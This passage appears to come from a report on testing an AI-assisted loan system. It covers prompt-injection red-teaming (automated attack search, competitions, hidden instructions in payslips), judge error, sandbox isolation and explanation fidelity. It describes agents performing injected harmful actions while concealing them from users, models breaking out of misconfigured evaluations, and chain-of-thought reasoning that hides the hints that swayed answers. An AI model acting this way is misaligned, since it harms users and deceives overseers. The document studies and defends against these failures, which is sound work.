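Knowing the defence also helps the attacker. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without information about the defence and 95% with a full description. The searches also needed fairly few queries. Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches needed 13 queries or fewer, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200.

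Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside text. These defences automatically defeat the attack in most of their test cases, because the text arrives too late to add a step. They also prevent the agent from doing tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads, so a fair test has to include some of those tasks.

People still found attacks that the search missed. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the participants and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the humans because many of them worked on each scenario, whereas the search had a single run. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

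A sensible testing plan starts with the methods that need the fewest resources. Fixed attacks run in minutes and can check every new version of the application for known weaknesses. Automated search then targets the complete application, using knowledge of its defences. Human red teams work last, on whatever has withstood both.

### What a success rate counts

In the human competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9.3% of attempts without a defence and in 23.8% with a filter called PromptGuard in front of it. A filter that only blocks text is unlikely to have made attacks easier. More likely, people with different levels of skill and persistence attacked the two versions. The success rate per attempt in an open competition depends on the attackers as well as the system.

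An attack success rate also depends on what is counted. The competition that Zou and colleagues describe ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with nearly 2,000 participants and 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. The average success rate in the published results is higher, at 12.7%, probably because it counts user sessions, which can contain several attempts. Participants also made every model show every forbidden behaviour at least once, so the rate is 100% if each pair of model and behaviour is counted once. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent could read any of these three figures as the attack success rate.

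A later competition shows the same spread for one model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The security firm Gray Swan organised the competition, and staff of the British and American government AI institutes contributed to the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model. Only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded, yet participants defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios. On a different Gray Swan test of very strong attacks, the same model failed 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the failure rate within a hundred attempts would be over 99%, so the model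 probably resisted nearly every attack in some scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues also required *concealment*, meaning that the agent's final message to the user must not reveal the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. Concealment is a reasonable requirement when an alert user could undo the damage. If a payment cannot be reversed, the lender should use the 16% figure instead.

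They describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. This advantage does raise the rates, but "upper bound" seems too strong because the average also includes many clumsy attempts, and an expert with the same information could do better.

The 44 attacks in their collection that had defeated Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had defeated Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. A tester building a fixed attack set should therefore collect attacks that have succeeded against robust models. Successful attacks also often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so the tester should run each one several times before concluding that a vulnerability has been repaired.

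### When a language model judges the result

Code can check whether the system sent an email, but it cannot check whether a summary misleads the officer, so testers often give that kind of question to a second language model, called an *automated judge*. Dziemian and colleagues used code to check actions and a judge to score the final message, and most of their scenarios required both.

A judge's errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks really succeed, and the judge misses 10% of the successes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the failures. It reports 90 real successes and 495 false ones, so the published rate is 5.85% instead of 1%. If the tester knows the false-alarm rate *f* and the miss rate *m*, the true rate follows from the reported rate *r*:

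> true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (1 − *f* − *m*)

With the figures above, this gives back 1%. But if the tester wrongly believes *f* is 4%, the result is about 2.2%, more than twice the true value. At low success rates, it is therefore safer to have people read every case the judge marks as a success.

They also need to read a random sample of the remaining cases. In the example, the judge marks 9,415 attacks as failures. If people check 299 of these and find no mistakes, the judge is probably wrong about fewer than 1% of the 9,415, but that could still leave up to 94 successful attacks undetected. A larger sample, or a code check that catches the worst effects directly, would reduce this uncertainty.

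*SARSteer* (2025), which studies a defence for models that process speech, includes a good example of such a check. Human reviewers labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdict, the model's identity or whether the defence was on. Compared with their labels, the judge raised 43 false alarms and missed three harmful responses. In each false alarm, the model had clearly refused and then added harmless remarks on the topic, such as advice on prevention, so the topic itself apparently triggered the judge's error.

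Those error rates may not hold for a different attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and finds that their errors inflate reported success rates. The inflation is greatest for attacks that generate many variants and keep any that the judge marks as successful. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and independent errors, 50 variants would produce at least one false success 92% of the time, even against a system that never fails. The tester should therefore check the judge again for each type of attack.

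An attacker can also influence the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that manipulated text can substantially raise judges' scores. This can happen even when nobody intends it, because an automated search favours whatever scores well. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the search produced text that repeated a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing anything about the defence. The researchers therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

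Human review can introduce its own bias if it corrects only one type of error. In the 2025 competition, automated judges made the first decision and experts from the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals. Participants had good reason to appeal when a judge rejected their attack, but none when it wrongly accepted one.

### Figures from 2026

AI companies now publish prompt-injection results in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the model's results on an indirect-injection benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes that benchmark to Gray Swan and also reports a separate test of browser agents. The table includes OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as well,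 from an update of 3 August.

| Model | Test | Attack success | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | The model in a shared test setting |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan benchmark | 16.5% within 15 | The model in a shared test setting |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 20.0% within 15 | The model in a shared test setting |
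| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents | 0% across 129 scenarios | An agent in Anthropic's own software |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% on average | The model in OpenAI's test environments |

The benchmark compares models from several companies, so its figures are best read as measurements of the models. The browser result is closer to a measurement of a product, but interpreting it requires knowing which safeguards Anthropic had switched on. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real use, a result with no failures would rule out only failure rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages do not give the probability of a breach in a deployed product.

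The results also depend on the test. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the other two GPT-5.6 variants, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol, at 3.32% and 2.94%. Schneier on Security reports that the other variants are less robust than Sol on the Gray Swan benchmark. Because these rankings conflict, a lender choosing between the variants would have to run its own test.

OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is significantly better at resisting *jailbreaks*, which are attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions. This claim concerns direct misuse, so it is not evidence that payslips pose less risk to the lender.

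Tests of finished products are becoming more common. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for indirect injections against "production agent harnesses", the software around the model in real use. The contest's results should be more useful to a system tester than another ranking of models. But a harness that a company sells to everyone lacks the lender's own documents, rules and officers.

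### Hidden text in a payslip, from the reader to the decision

Suppose an attack team runs the 299 campaigns from the lender's robustness requirement, hiding text in the uploaded documents. The tester counts a campaign as successful at a given point if any of its submissions succeeds there. The results in this table are invented.

| Point of measurement | What counts as success | Successful campaigns |
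|---|---|---|
| Document reader | The extracted income or repayments differ from the readable figures | 120 (40%) |
| Score | The application moves into the range that officers usually approve | 90 (30%) |
| Policy rules | The application passes the 40% rule and reaches an officer | 60 (20%) |
| Final decision | The officer approves the loan | 4 (1.3%) |

The requirement permits no approvals, so the system fails. With four approvals in 299, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The supplier of the document reader might report 40% and the lender 1.3%, and both would be correct because they measured different things.

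To count successful attacks by their effect on the score, the tester also has to submit a clean copy of each application. The rules refuse these applicants because of their repayments, but some may have excellent scores even without the attack, so only a change from the clean copy's score is due to the attack.

The final decision also affects which attacks the team should try. If the team targets only the document reader, any false income counts as a success, even €9,000, which no officer would believe. The applicant who earns €2,400 needs only €2,650 to pass the rule, and an officer who glances at her payslip may overlook the €250 difference. A better document reader might stop most of the 120 campaigns but still let through the four that change the final decision.

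The officers refused 56 of the 60 applications that reached them, but they may have been unusually careful if they knew about the test. The tester should mix the altered applications with ordinary ones without revealing which are which. The lender can tell its officers in advance that such tests sometimes take place.

The same test must also measure whether the system still does its job. Many scanned documents contain an invisible layer of text that makes them searchable, so a filter that rejects all hidden text would turn away honest applicants. The requirement that 98% of eligible honest applications reach an officer guards against this. To measure utility under attack, the tester can plant an instruction in the payment reference on an honest applicant's bank statement and check whether her application still reaches an officer with the correct figures.

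### Keeping the test away from real systems

A successful attack on an agent makes it do something harmful, so the test needs an environment where harmful actions have no real consequences. AgentDojo provides one because its tools are simulated. When an agent sends an email, the tool adds an entry to a simulated mailbox that the tester can inspect, and no real email is sent. The lender's assistant would need a copy of its system with invented customers, a local mail server and passwords that work only in the test.

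The network connection needs its own check. Before the first attack, the tester can run a harmless program inside the environment that tries to contact an outside server the tester owns. If the message arrives, the environment isn't closed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI says its precautions for developing GPT-6 Astra include stricter isolation and monitoring every step a model takes. For the lender, monitoring would mean someone can see the assistant's actions during the test and stop it.

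Isolation can make a test less realistic. If every outside connection fails, the agent may abandon tasks it would normally complete, causing the attack to fail too. Simulated services solve this if their replies are believable. Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to generate the tools' replies in some of their scenarios. This approach is flexible, but it exposes the simulator to the injected text as well. Prewritten replies or working copies of the services avoid that problem but take longer to build.

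People taking part in a system test can also contact the world outside the test environment. A careful loan officer who doubts a payslip may phone the employer named on it or ask a credit agency about the applicant. The tester has to supply a phone number that reaches the test team and a simulated credit agency. Otherwise, the officer's best defence would either fail only because of the test setup or involve a real company. The tester should also remove the altered documents from the lender's archive afterwards, because another language model may later read them and follow the instructions they contain.

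## Checking that an explanation matches what the system did

The lender's letters must give applicants the real reason for a refusal. Researchers have many ways to check whether an explanation is true, but nearly all of them compare it with a single model. A tester can run them all on the scoring model and still not know whether the reasons in the letters are true.

### How LIME and SHAP explain a score

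Suppose the scoring model gives an applicant a 50% chance of repaying. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, assign each feature of her application, such as her income or time in her current job, a number for how much it raised or lowered that score.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. The method makes thousands of variants of the application, runs them through the model, and looks for a simple weighted sum *g* that gives nearly the same scores. It minimises

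> Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's score for variant *z*, π(*z*) is a weight that grows with the variant's similarity to the real application, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for using many features. The weights in *g* are the explanation, and they describe the model's behaviour only near this application. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if the model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The remaining error measures how poor the fit is, so a tester should ask for it along with the explanation.

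SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the average applicant scores 70%. Given only this applicant's income, the model would score her 62%. Given only her time in the job, it would score her 66%, and given both, it scores her 50%. If income is added first, it accounts for 8 of the 20 lost points and time in the job for 12. If time in the job is added first, it accounts for 4 and income for 16. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so income gets −12 and time in the job gets −8.

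*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a model's score among its features that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the average score and the actual score. A missing feature must get no share. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, that feature's share must not shrink.

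The proof covers exact values, but twenty features have over a million possible subsets, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample and often assume that the features vary independently. Under that assumption, a program may score applicants who pay more income tax than they earn, and the explanation will partly reflect the model's scores for applicants who can't exist. Checking that the shares add up to −20 doesn't reveal this problem, because incorrect shares can also add up to −20.

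### Checks on the explanation of one model

*RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers, proposes two tests that need no human judge. In the *deletion test*, the tester removes parts of the input in the order the explanation ranks them, most important first, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the ranking is right, confidence drops sharply, so the area under the confidence curve is small. The *insertion test* starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking makes confidence rise quickly.

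Both tests give the model inputs unlike any it learned from. If the lender's forgery detector marks a payslip as forged because of the income digits, the tester can blank out those digits and see whether the result changes. But the grey hole this leaves may itself make the payslip look forged. The tester should therefore also blank out equally large areas at random and compare the two curves.

*Stability* tests check whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) measures this by the largest ratio of change in the explanation *e* to change in the input, over all inputs *x*′ close to *x*:

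> *L*(*x*) = max ‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖

The explanations from LIME and SHAP were stable for a simple linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that LIME can also give two different explanations of the same application, because it draws new variants every time it runs. Running LIME twice on each application is one of the easiest checks.

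An explanation that changes between two similar applicants may still be correct, because the model may really treat them differently. To find out, the tester also has to record the model's output. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, reports a test that varied the radiation dose and rotation of synthetic breast X-rays. The model's accuracy in finding lesions stayed stable, but the heatmaps meant to show which areas it had relied on shifted noticeably. Because accuracy was stable, the heatmaps are more likely to be at fault, though a network can reach the same correct answer from different parts of a picture.

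The *randomisation check* detects explanations that look convincing whatever the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change in both cases. Maps based on plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps for a network with random weights as for the trained one. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

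People are poor judges of whether an explanation matches what the system did. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised much of a network, some explanation methods still produced a picture with a visible outline of a bird, although the underlying values no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for "bird" and which against.

The check's result also depends on the test pictures, according to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). When the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed. The original check may have been too harsh on guided backpropagation, because nearly any map will highlight the object in a picture that contains only one. Passing is still weak evidence, because it shows only that the explanation depends on the model somehow.

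For the scoring model, the supplier can shuffle the repayment outcomes among past borrowers, retrain the model, and check whether applicants still get the same main reasons for their scores. If they do, the reasons come from the explanation method or the applicants' data and have little to do with what the model learned about repayment.

Asking an expert whether an explanation looks right tests its plausibility, which Lago and colleagues distinguish from its fidelity to what the system did. If a heatmap highlights healthy tissue, the heatmap may be wrong, or the model may have relied on the wrong region, in which case an accurate heatmap should look implausible.

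### When the measures disagree

These checks can favour different explanation methods. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method, LPI, on models simple enough for the researchers to know each feature's true contribution. LIME came closest to the true contributions but appeared to be the least stable. Which method was most stable depended on the measure. It was SHAP by the ratio given above, and LPI by two measures based on the five most important features.

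An explanation can be perfectly stable without being faithful to what the system did. For example, a program that gives every applicant the reason "income too low" never changes its explanation but is often wrong. The open-source toolkits Quantus and OpenXAI collect many measures of explanation quality, which makes it easy to run several and report only the flattering results. Testers should therefore name the measure in the pass criterion before the test. For the lender, it should be a measure of fidelity, with a stability measure used as a warning sign.

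### A true account of the wrong part

Suppose the applicant who earns €2,400 and would have to repay €1,060 a month receives a letter saying she was refused because of her short time in her job. SHAP correctly shows that this lowered her score from the scoring model most. But she was refused under the 40% rule, and would have been even after thirty years in the same job, so the letter gives the wrong reason for the refusal.

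The same can happen when a document-reading error or a loan officer causes the refusal. None of the component checks would reveal this, because they all test explanations of the scoring model's output.

Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) likewise observe in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that most methods explain model outputs and overlook the rest of the workflow. Their alternative covers six components: the data, the analysis set-up, the learning process, the model's output, its quality, and the channel through which explanations reach people. This is much broader than SHAP, but it is still organised around how a model is made and used. It has no obvious place for a policy rule that overrides the model's score or an officer who ignores the score.

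The rule is the easiest part to explain, because a program can copy the reason for a refusal from the rule's log into the letter. Running SHAP on these cases takes the lender more work and gives a worse explanation.

### Four tests of the letter

A tester needs the system's records to check its explanations. For every application, the lender has to keep the uploaded documents, the extracted figures, the score, each rule's inputs and result, the officer's decision and notes, and the version of every part of the system. With these records, the tester can run four tests.

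The tester takes a refusal, uses the system's records to find which component caused it and why, and compares this with each reason stated in the refusal letter.

| Cause of the refusal | What a true letter contains | What the tester compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| A policy rule | The limit and the figures the rule compared | The rule's log entry |
| A misread document | The wrong figure, so that the applicant can dispute it | The extracted figure and the document itself |
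| An officer who followed a low score | The main factors behind the score, and the fact that the officer relied on it | A tested explanation of the score, and the officer's notes |
| An officer's own judgement | The officer's actual reason | The notes, and decisions on altered copies |

Officers' notes need their own check because people also give reasons that didn't affect their decisions. If an officer writes that they refused an application because of a temporary contract, the tester can give other officers copies of the application that list a permanent contract instead. If they refuse those just as often, the contract probably wasn't the reason, although the first officer may be stricter than the others.

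Under the lender's explainability requirement, the tester must make the change given in the explanation, such as setting income to €2,650, in a copy of the application and check that the refusal disappears.

**A tester can change a factor that, according to the explanation, has no effect.** Suppose the lender tells applicants that the purpose of the loan doesn't affect its decisions. A SHAP value of zero for the purpose would support this for the scoring model, but the officers also see the purpose. The tester takes 300 applications that reach an officer and randomly assigns 150 the purpose "car" and 150 "debt consolidation". If officers refuse 45 of the "car" applications and 63 of the others, the refusal rates differ by 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 23, so the statement to applicants is probably false. Borderline applications are the most useful for this test,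 because officers would refuse a hopeless one whatever its purpose.

The lender can compare each letter with the logged decision and the version of the system that made it. Suppose the lender lowers its limit on repayments from 40% to 38% of income, but the program that writes the letters still has the old figure. The lender then refuses an applicant whose repayments would take 39% of her income, and her letter gives the limit as 40%. This comparison needs no judgement, so the lender can run it automatically before sending any letter.

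### Replaying 200 letters

The replay must start at the upload page. If the tester types the new income directly into the policy rule, the test skips the document reader and the program that connects the two. A careful replay has four steps:

1. Restore the versions of all parts that were in use on the day of the decision.
2. Resubmit the application unchanged and confirm that the system refuses it again.
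3. Make the stated change in every document that shows the figure, such as the payslip and the bank statement.
4. Submit the changed copy and record whether the refusal disappears.

The unchanged copy matters because a language model may give different results for the same document on different days. If some refusals disappear when the letter is unchanged, the tester can't attribute every reversal to the edit.

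Suppose the lender replays 200 letters about refusals by policy rules, as a rehearsal for the formal test of 299. All the unchanged copies fail again, as they should, and the stated change removes the refusal in 164 cases, or 82%. The 95% interval is 0.82 ± 1.96 · √(0.82 · 0.18 / 200), or about 77% to 87%. Even at the upper end, more than one letter in eight would give a change that doesn't work, whereas the requirement allows none in the formal test. The tester then sorts the 36 failures by cause:

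| Cause | Letters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The letter explained the score, but a rule had refused | 14 | "Longer time in your job", when repayments were over the limit |
| Another rule also refused | 11 | The higher income satisfied the 40% rule, but the applicant was still below the minimum age of her bank account |
| The document reader misread the changed document | 6 | The reader took €2,650 for €2,560 |
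| The letter rounded the figure | 5 | The rule required €2,657.50 and the letter gave €2,657 |

The invented figures show that a single percentage can arise from very different failures. In the 14 cases at the top, the explanation of the score may have passed every component check. In the next 11, the letter gave a true reason but left out another, so the applicant could have followed its advice and failed again. In the six misreadings, the letter described the rule correctly, but the system's behavior didn't match the letter. A tester who started the replay at the rule would have counted those six as successes.

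A high reversal rate can also come from advice that overstates the change needed. If every letter told applicants to earn €20,000 a month, nearly all the refusals would be reversed at that income. The tester should therefore also try a slightly smaller change than the stated one. An income of €2,640 allows repayments of €1,056, so the applicant with repayments of €1,060 should still be refused. If she is approved, the letter overstated the income she needed.

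A replay can't detect every false explanation either. The applicant in the earlier example earns €3,400, but the language model misreads her payslip as €2,400. Her letter gives €2,650 as the income she would have needed. When the tester puts €2,650 on the payslip, the model reads it correctly and the refusal disappears, so the letter passes. The tester can discover that she was never over the limit only by comparing the extracted income with the original payslip.

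### Hints planted in a language model's input

Explanations from the lender's assistant for loan officers are harder to check. Suppose an officer asks whether an application looks sound, and the assistant recommends a refusal and gives reasons. The language model generates the reasons in the same way as the recommendation, as text that fits what came before, and no log records what actually led to the recommendation. The model's *chain of thought*, the steps that many models write out before answering, looks like such a log but may leave out factors that affected the recommendation.

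To test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful, researchers ask it a question, ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint almost certainly caused the switch, so a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this design to show that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the design to two *reasoning models*, which developers train to produce long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models without such training seem to acknowledge hints even less often. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other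 Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared the two groups and found that ordinary models rarely mentioned the hint.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint. A text hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its cases, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9%, the highest. Model size explained almost none of the difference between models.

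| Hint | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer is right | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contain the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The result for earlier conversations should worry the lender most, because its assistant keeps notes from one case to the next. A note that the assistant leaned towards refusing a similar applicant could sway it towards refusing again, without appearing in its stated reasons. The 35.5% is a reason to run the test on the assistant, but it doesn't predict the assistant's result, because exam questions are very different from loan applications.

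These figures depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the one by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a looser standard for counting an acknowledgement. Whether a hint is harmful or helpful may also matter. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the same model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A test that uses only misleading hints could therefore miss most unreported influences.

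### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

How often a chain of thought is found to acknowledge the hint depends on the method used to check. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for typical phrases gave an acknowledgment rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models for the unclear cases raised it to 82.6%, and a single, stricter language-model judge gave 69.7%. The ranking of models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the panel and seventh under the strict judge.

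Most of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging a hint. If a chain of thought begins "the professor thinks it is B, but let me work it out" and then reaches B by another argument, it mentions the hint but presents the answer as independent. For the professor hints, the phrase search and panel together counted 97.3% of cases as faithful, while the strict judge counted 53.9%. The strict standard seems better suited to the lender, because an officer needs to know what the recommendation is based on. But Young compared the methods only with one another, not with human labels, so the strict judge's error rate is unknown.

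Which text the tester examines also matters. Officers normally see the assistant's answer but not the chain of thought before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed the hint, and searched the answer and the chain of thought separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
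| Both | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A keyword search found such words in 93% of the chains of thought from OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its answers. The search is crude, since words like "source" or "evaluation" can appear for other reasons, and a short answer has less room for them than a long chain of thought. But the gap is so large that a supplier's figure for the chain of thought can't be used to judge the fidelity of what the officer reads, so the system test has to score the text on the officer's screen.

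### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Researchers also test the counterfactuals that language models write to explain their own answers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. Larger models changed their answer more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. The models come from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had only two labels to choose from, so the trend may not hold for newer systems or harder tasks.

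Explanations can become more plausible to people while becoming less faithful to what the model did. When Kalyvas and colleagues prompted the models to name the key evidence before editing, the edits became smaller and agreed better with the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the models' answers less often.

The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, though Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim they were the smallest possible. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models could easily produce changes that reversed their answers, but the changes were often far larger than necessary, like the advice to earn €20,000 a month. The lender should therefore calculate the change it gives in its letters from the rule itself, rather than ask a language model for one.

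Another test changes the explanation but keeps the question the same. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes a version in which a model answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt. The model then rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and a new session answers the question using the rewritten explanation. If the answer changes as intended, the original explanation counts as faithful. This shows that the model responds to explanations it reads, but not that its original answer came from the explanation, because a model that accepts any explanation in its prompt would get a perfect score.

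For the lender's assistant, the most direct test is to plant a hint. The tester gets a recommendation for each of 300 applications, then asks again in a new session after adding a note that a similar applicant was refused. Suppose 30 recommendations change to refusals, and the reasons shown to the officer mention the note in 12 of them. That is 40%, but with only 30 cases the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 58%. Some of the 30 may have changed by chance, so the tester also needs to run the applications twice without the note to see how many recommendations change anyway. Even a rate of 100% would show only that the reasons include this one cause, and others could still be missing. Finding out whether the reasons help officers make better decisions requires a separate test with officers.

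## Checking that people can use the explanation

Suppose the 40% rule refuses an applicant and her letter reads "DSR 44.2%, limit 40.0%, NMI 2,400". Every figure matches the system's records, so the letter would pass the fidelity tests. But if she doesn't know that NMI means net monthly income, she can't notice that the system misread her payslip. The tester has to give the letter to people to find out whether they can understand it well enough to spot such an error.

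### Why a true explanation can fail its reader

The simplest reason people can't use an explanation is jargon. An explanation may also answer a question the reader didn't ask. Paterakis and colleagues describe engineers who hand over a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have explained the result. The people who have to act on the result want to know what a feasible change would do and whether the data are reliable. A loan officer who learns that an applicant's short time in the job took eight points off their score still doesn't know whether the system read the applicant's payslip correctly.

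The way an explanation is presented also affects how quickly and accurately people can use it. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people needed 140% more time with detailed diagrams of a classifier's reasoning than with heatmaps. Adding interactive arrows that highlighted similar images cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

A reader can fully understand an explanation and still accept a wrong recommendation because it came with reasons. This failure is the hardest to notice, and asking readers whether the explanation was clear won't reveal it, so the tester has to record whether they accept wrong recommendations.

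Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NISTIR 8312), treat truth and understanding as separate requirements. Their four principles are:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended readers understand the explanation.
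- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The letter full of abbreviations satisfies the first and third principles but not the second. Accuracy and meaning can also conflict, because a complete account of the scoring model would be useless to most applicants, while a one-line reason leaves things out. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the level of detail vary with the audience. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) also ties an explanation to a goal, so the same letter may be enough for an applicant to dispute a figure but not to plan the next application.

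Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluating knowledge limits. The lender's tester could submit cases that the designers didn't plan for, such as a payslip in a foreign currency, and check whether the officer gets a warning or a confident explanation.

### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation. In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users are observed doing their real task, such as loan officers deciding applications. *Human-grounded* evaluation uses a simpler task so that people without special training can take part. *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a proxy measure, such as the number of reasons in a letter.

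A proxy needs support from earlier studies with people. For example, a limit of three reasons per letter is a sensible test only if a study has shown that applicants understand shorter letters better. Simplified tasks can also mislead. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that asking people to guess a model's output can lead to different conclusions from measuring the decisions they make with its help.

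Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing a system's explanations with ones that people write. The lender could ask an experienced officer to write letters for the same refusals. If applicants do no better with those, rewording the automatic letters probably won't help much.

### Four study designs

**Predicting the system's output.** Participants look at, say, 20 applications with the system's results, and a random half of the participants also see the explanations. The tester then shows everyone the same new applications, without results or explanations, asks which ones the system would refuse, and compares how many predictions each group gets right. A common mistake is to leave the explanations on the new applications, where "income too low" gives away the answer. In a variant, participants see a refusal and its explanation and name a change that would reverse the result, which is close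 to what applicants must be able to do under the lender's requirement.

**Detecting errors.** The tester plants mistakes in some of the recommendations that the assistant gives the lender's officers. For example, the assistant may recommend a refusal because it misread an income of €3,400 as €2,400. Officers judge whether each recommendation is sound, and a control group sees the same recommendations without explanations. The tester counts both the wrong recommendations that officers catch and the sound ones they reject, because an officer who rejects everything catches every error. These studies often contain far more errors than real work does, which makes officers unusually alert.

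**Deciding with and without the explanation.** In this test, officers decide the applications themselves. One group works alone, a second sees the recommendation and the assistant's confidence in it, and a third sees the explanation as well. The test measures the share of correct decisions and the time taken. Many studies leave out the second group and so attribute the recommendation's benefit to the explanation.

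The tester also has to choose when officers see the advice. If they answer before seeing it, the tester can tell who changed their mind afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies, 20 of which used this order. But committing to an answer first may make people think harder than they would at work, so a system test should show the advice at the same point as the officers' normal screen does.

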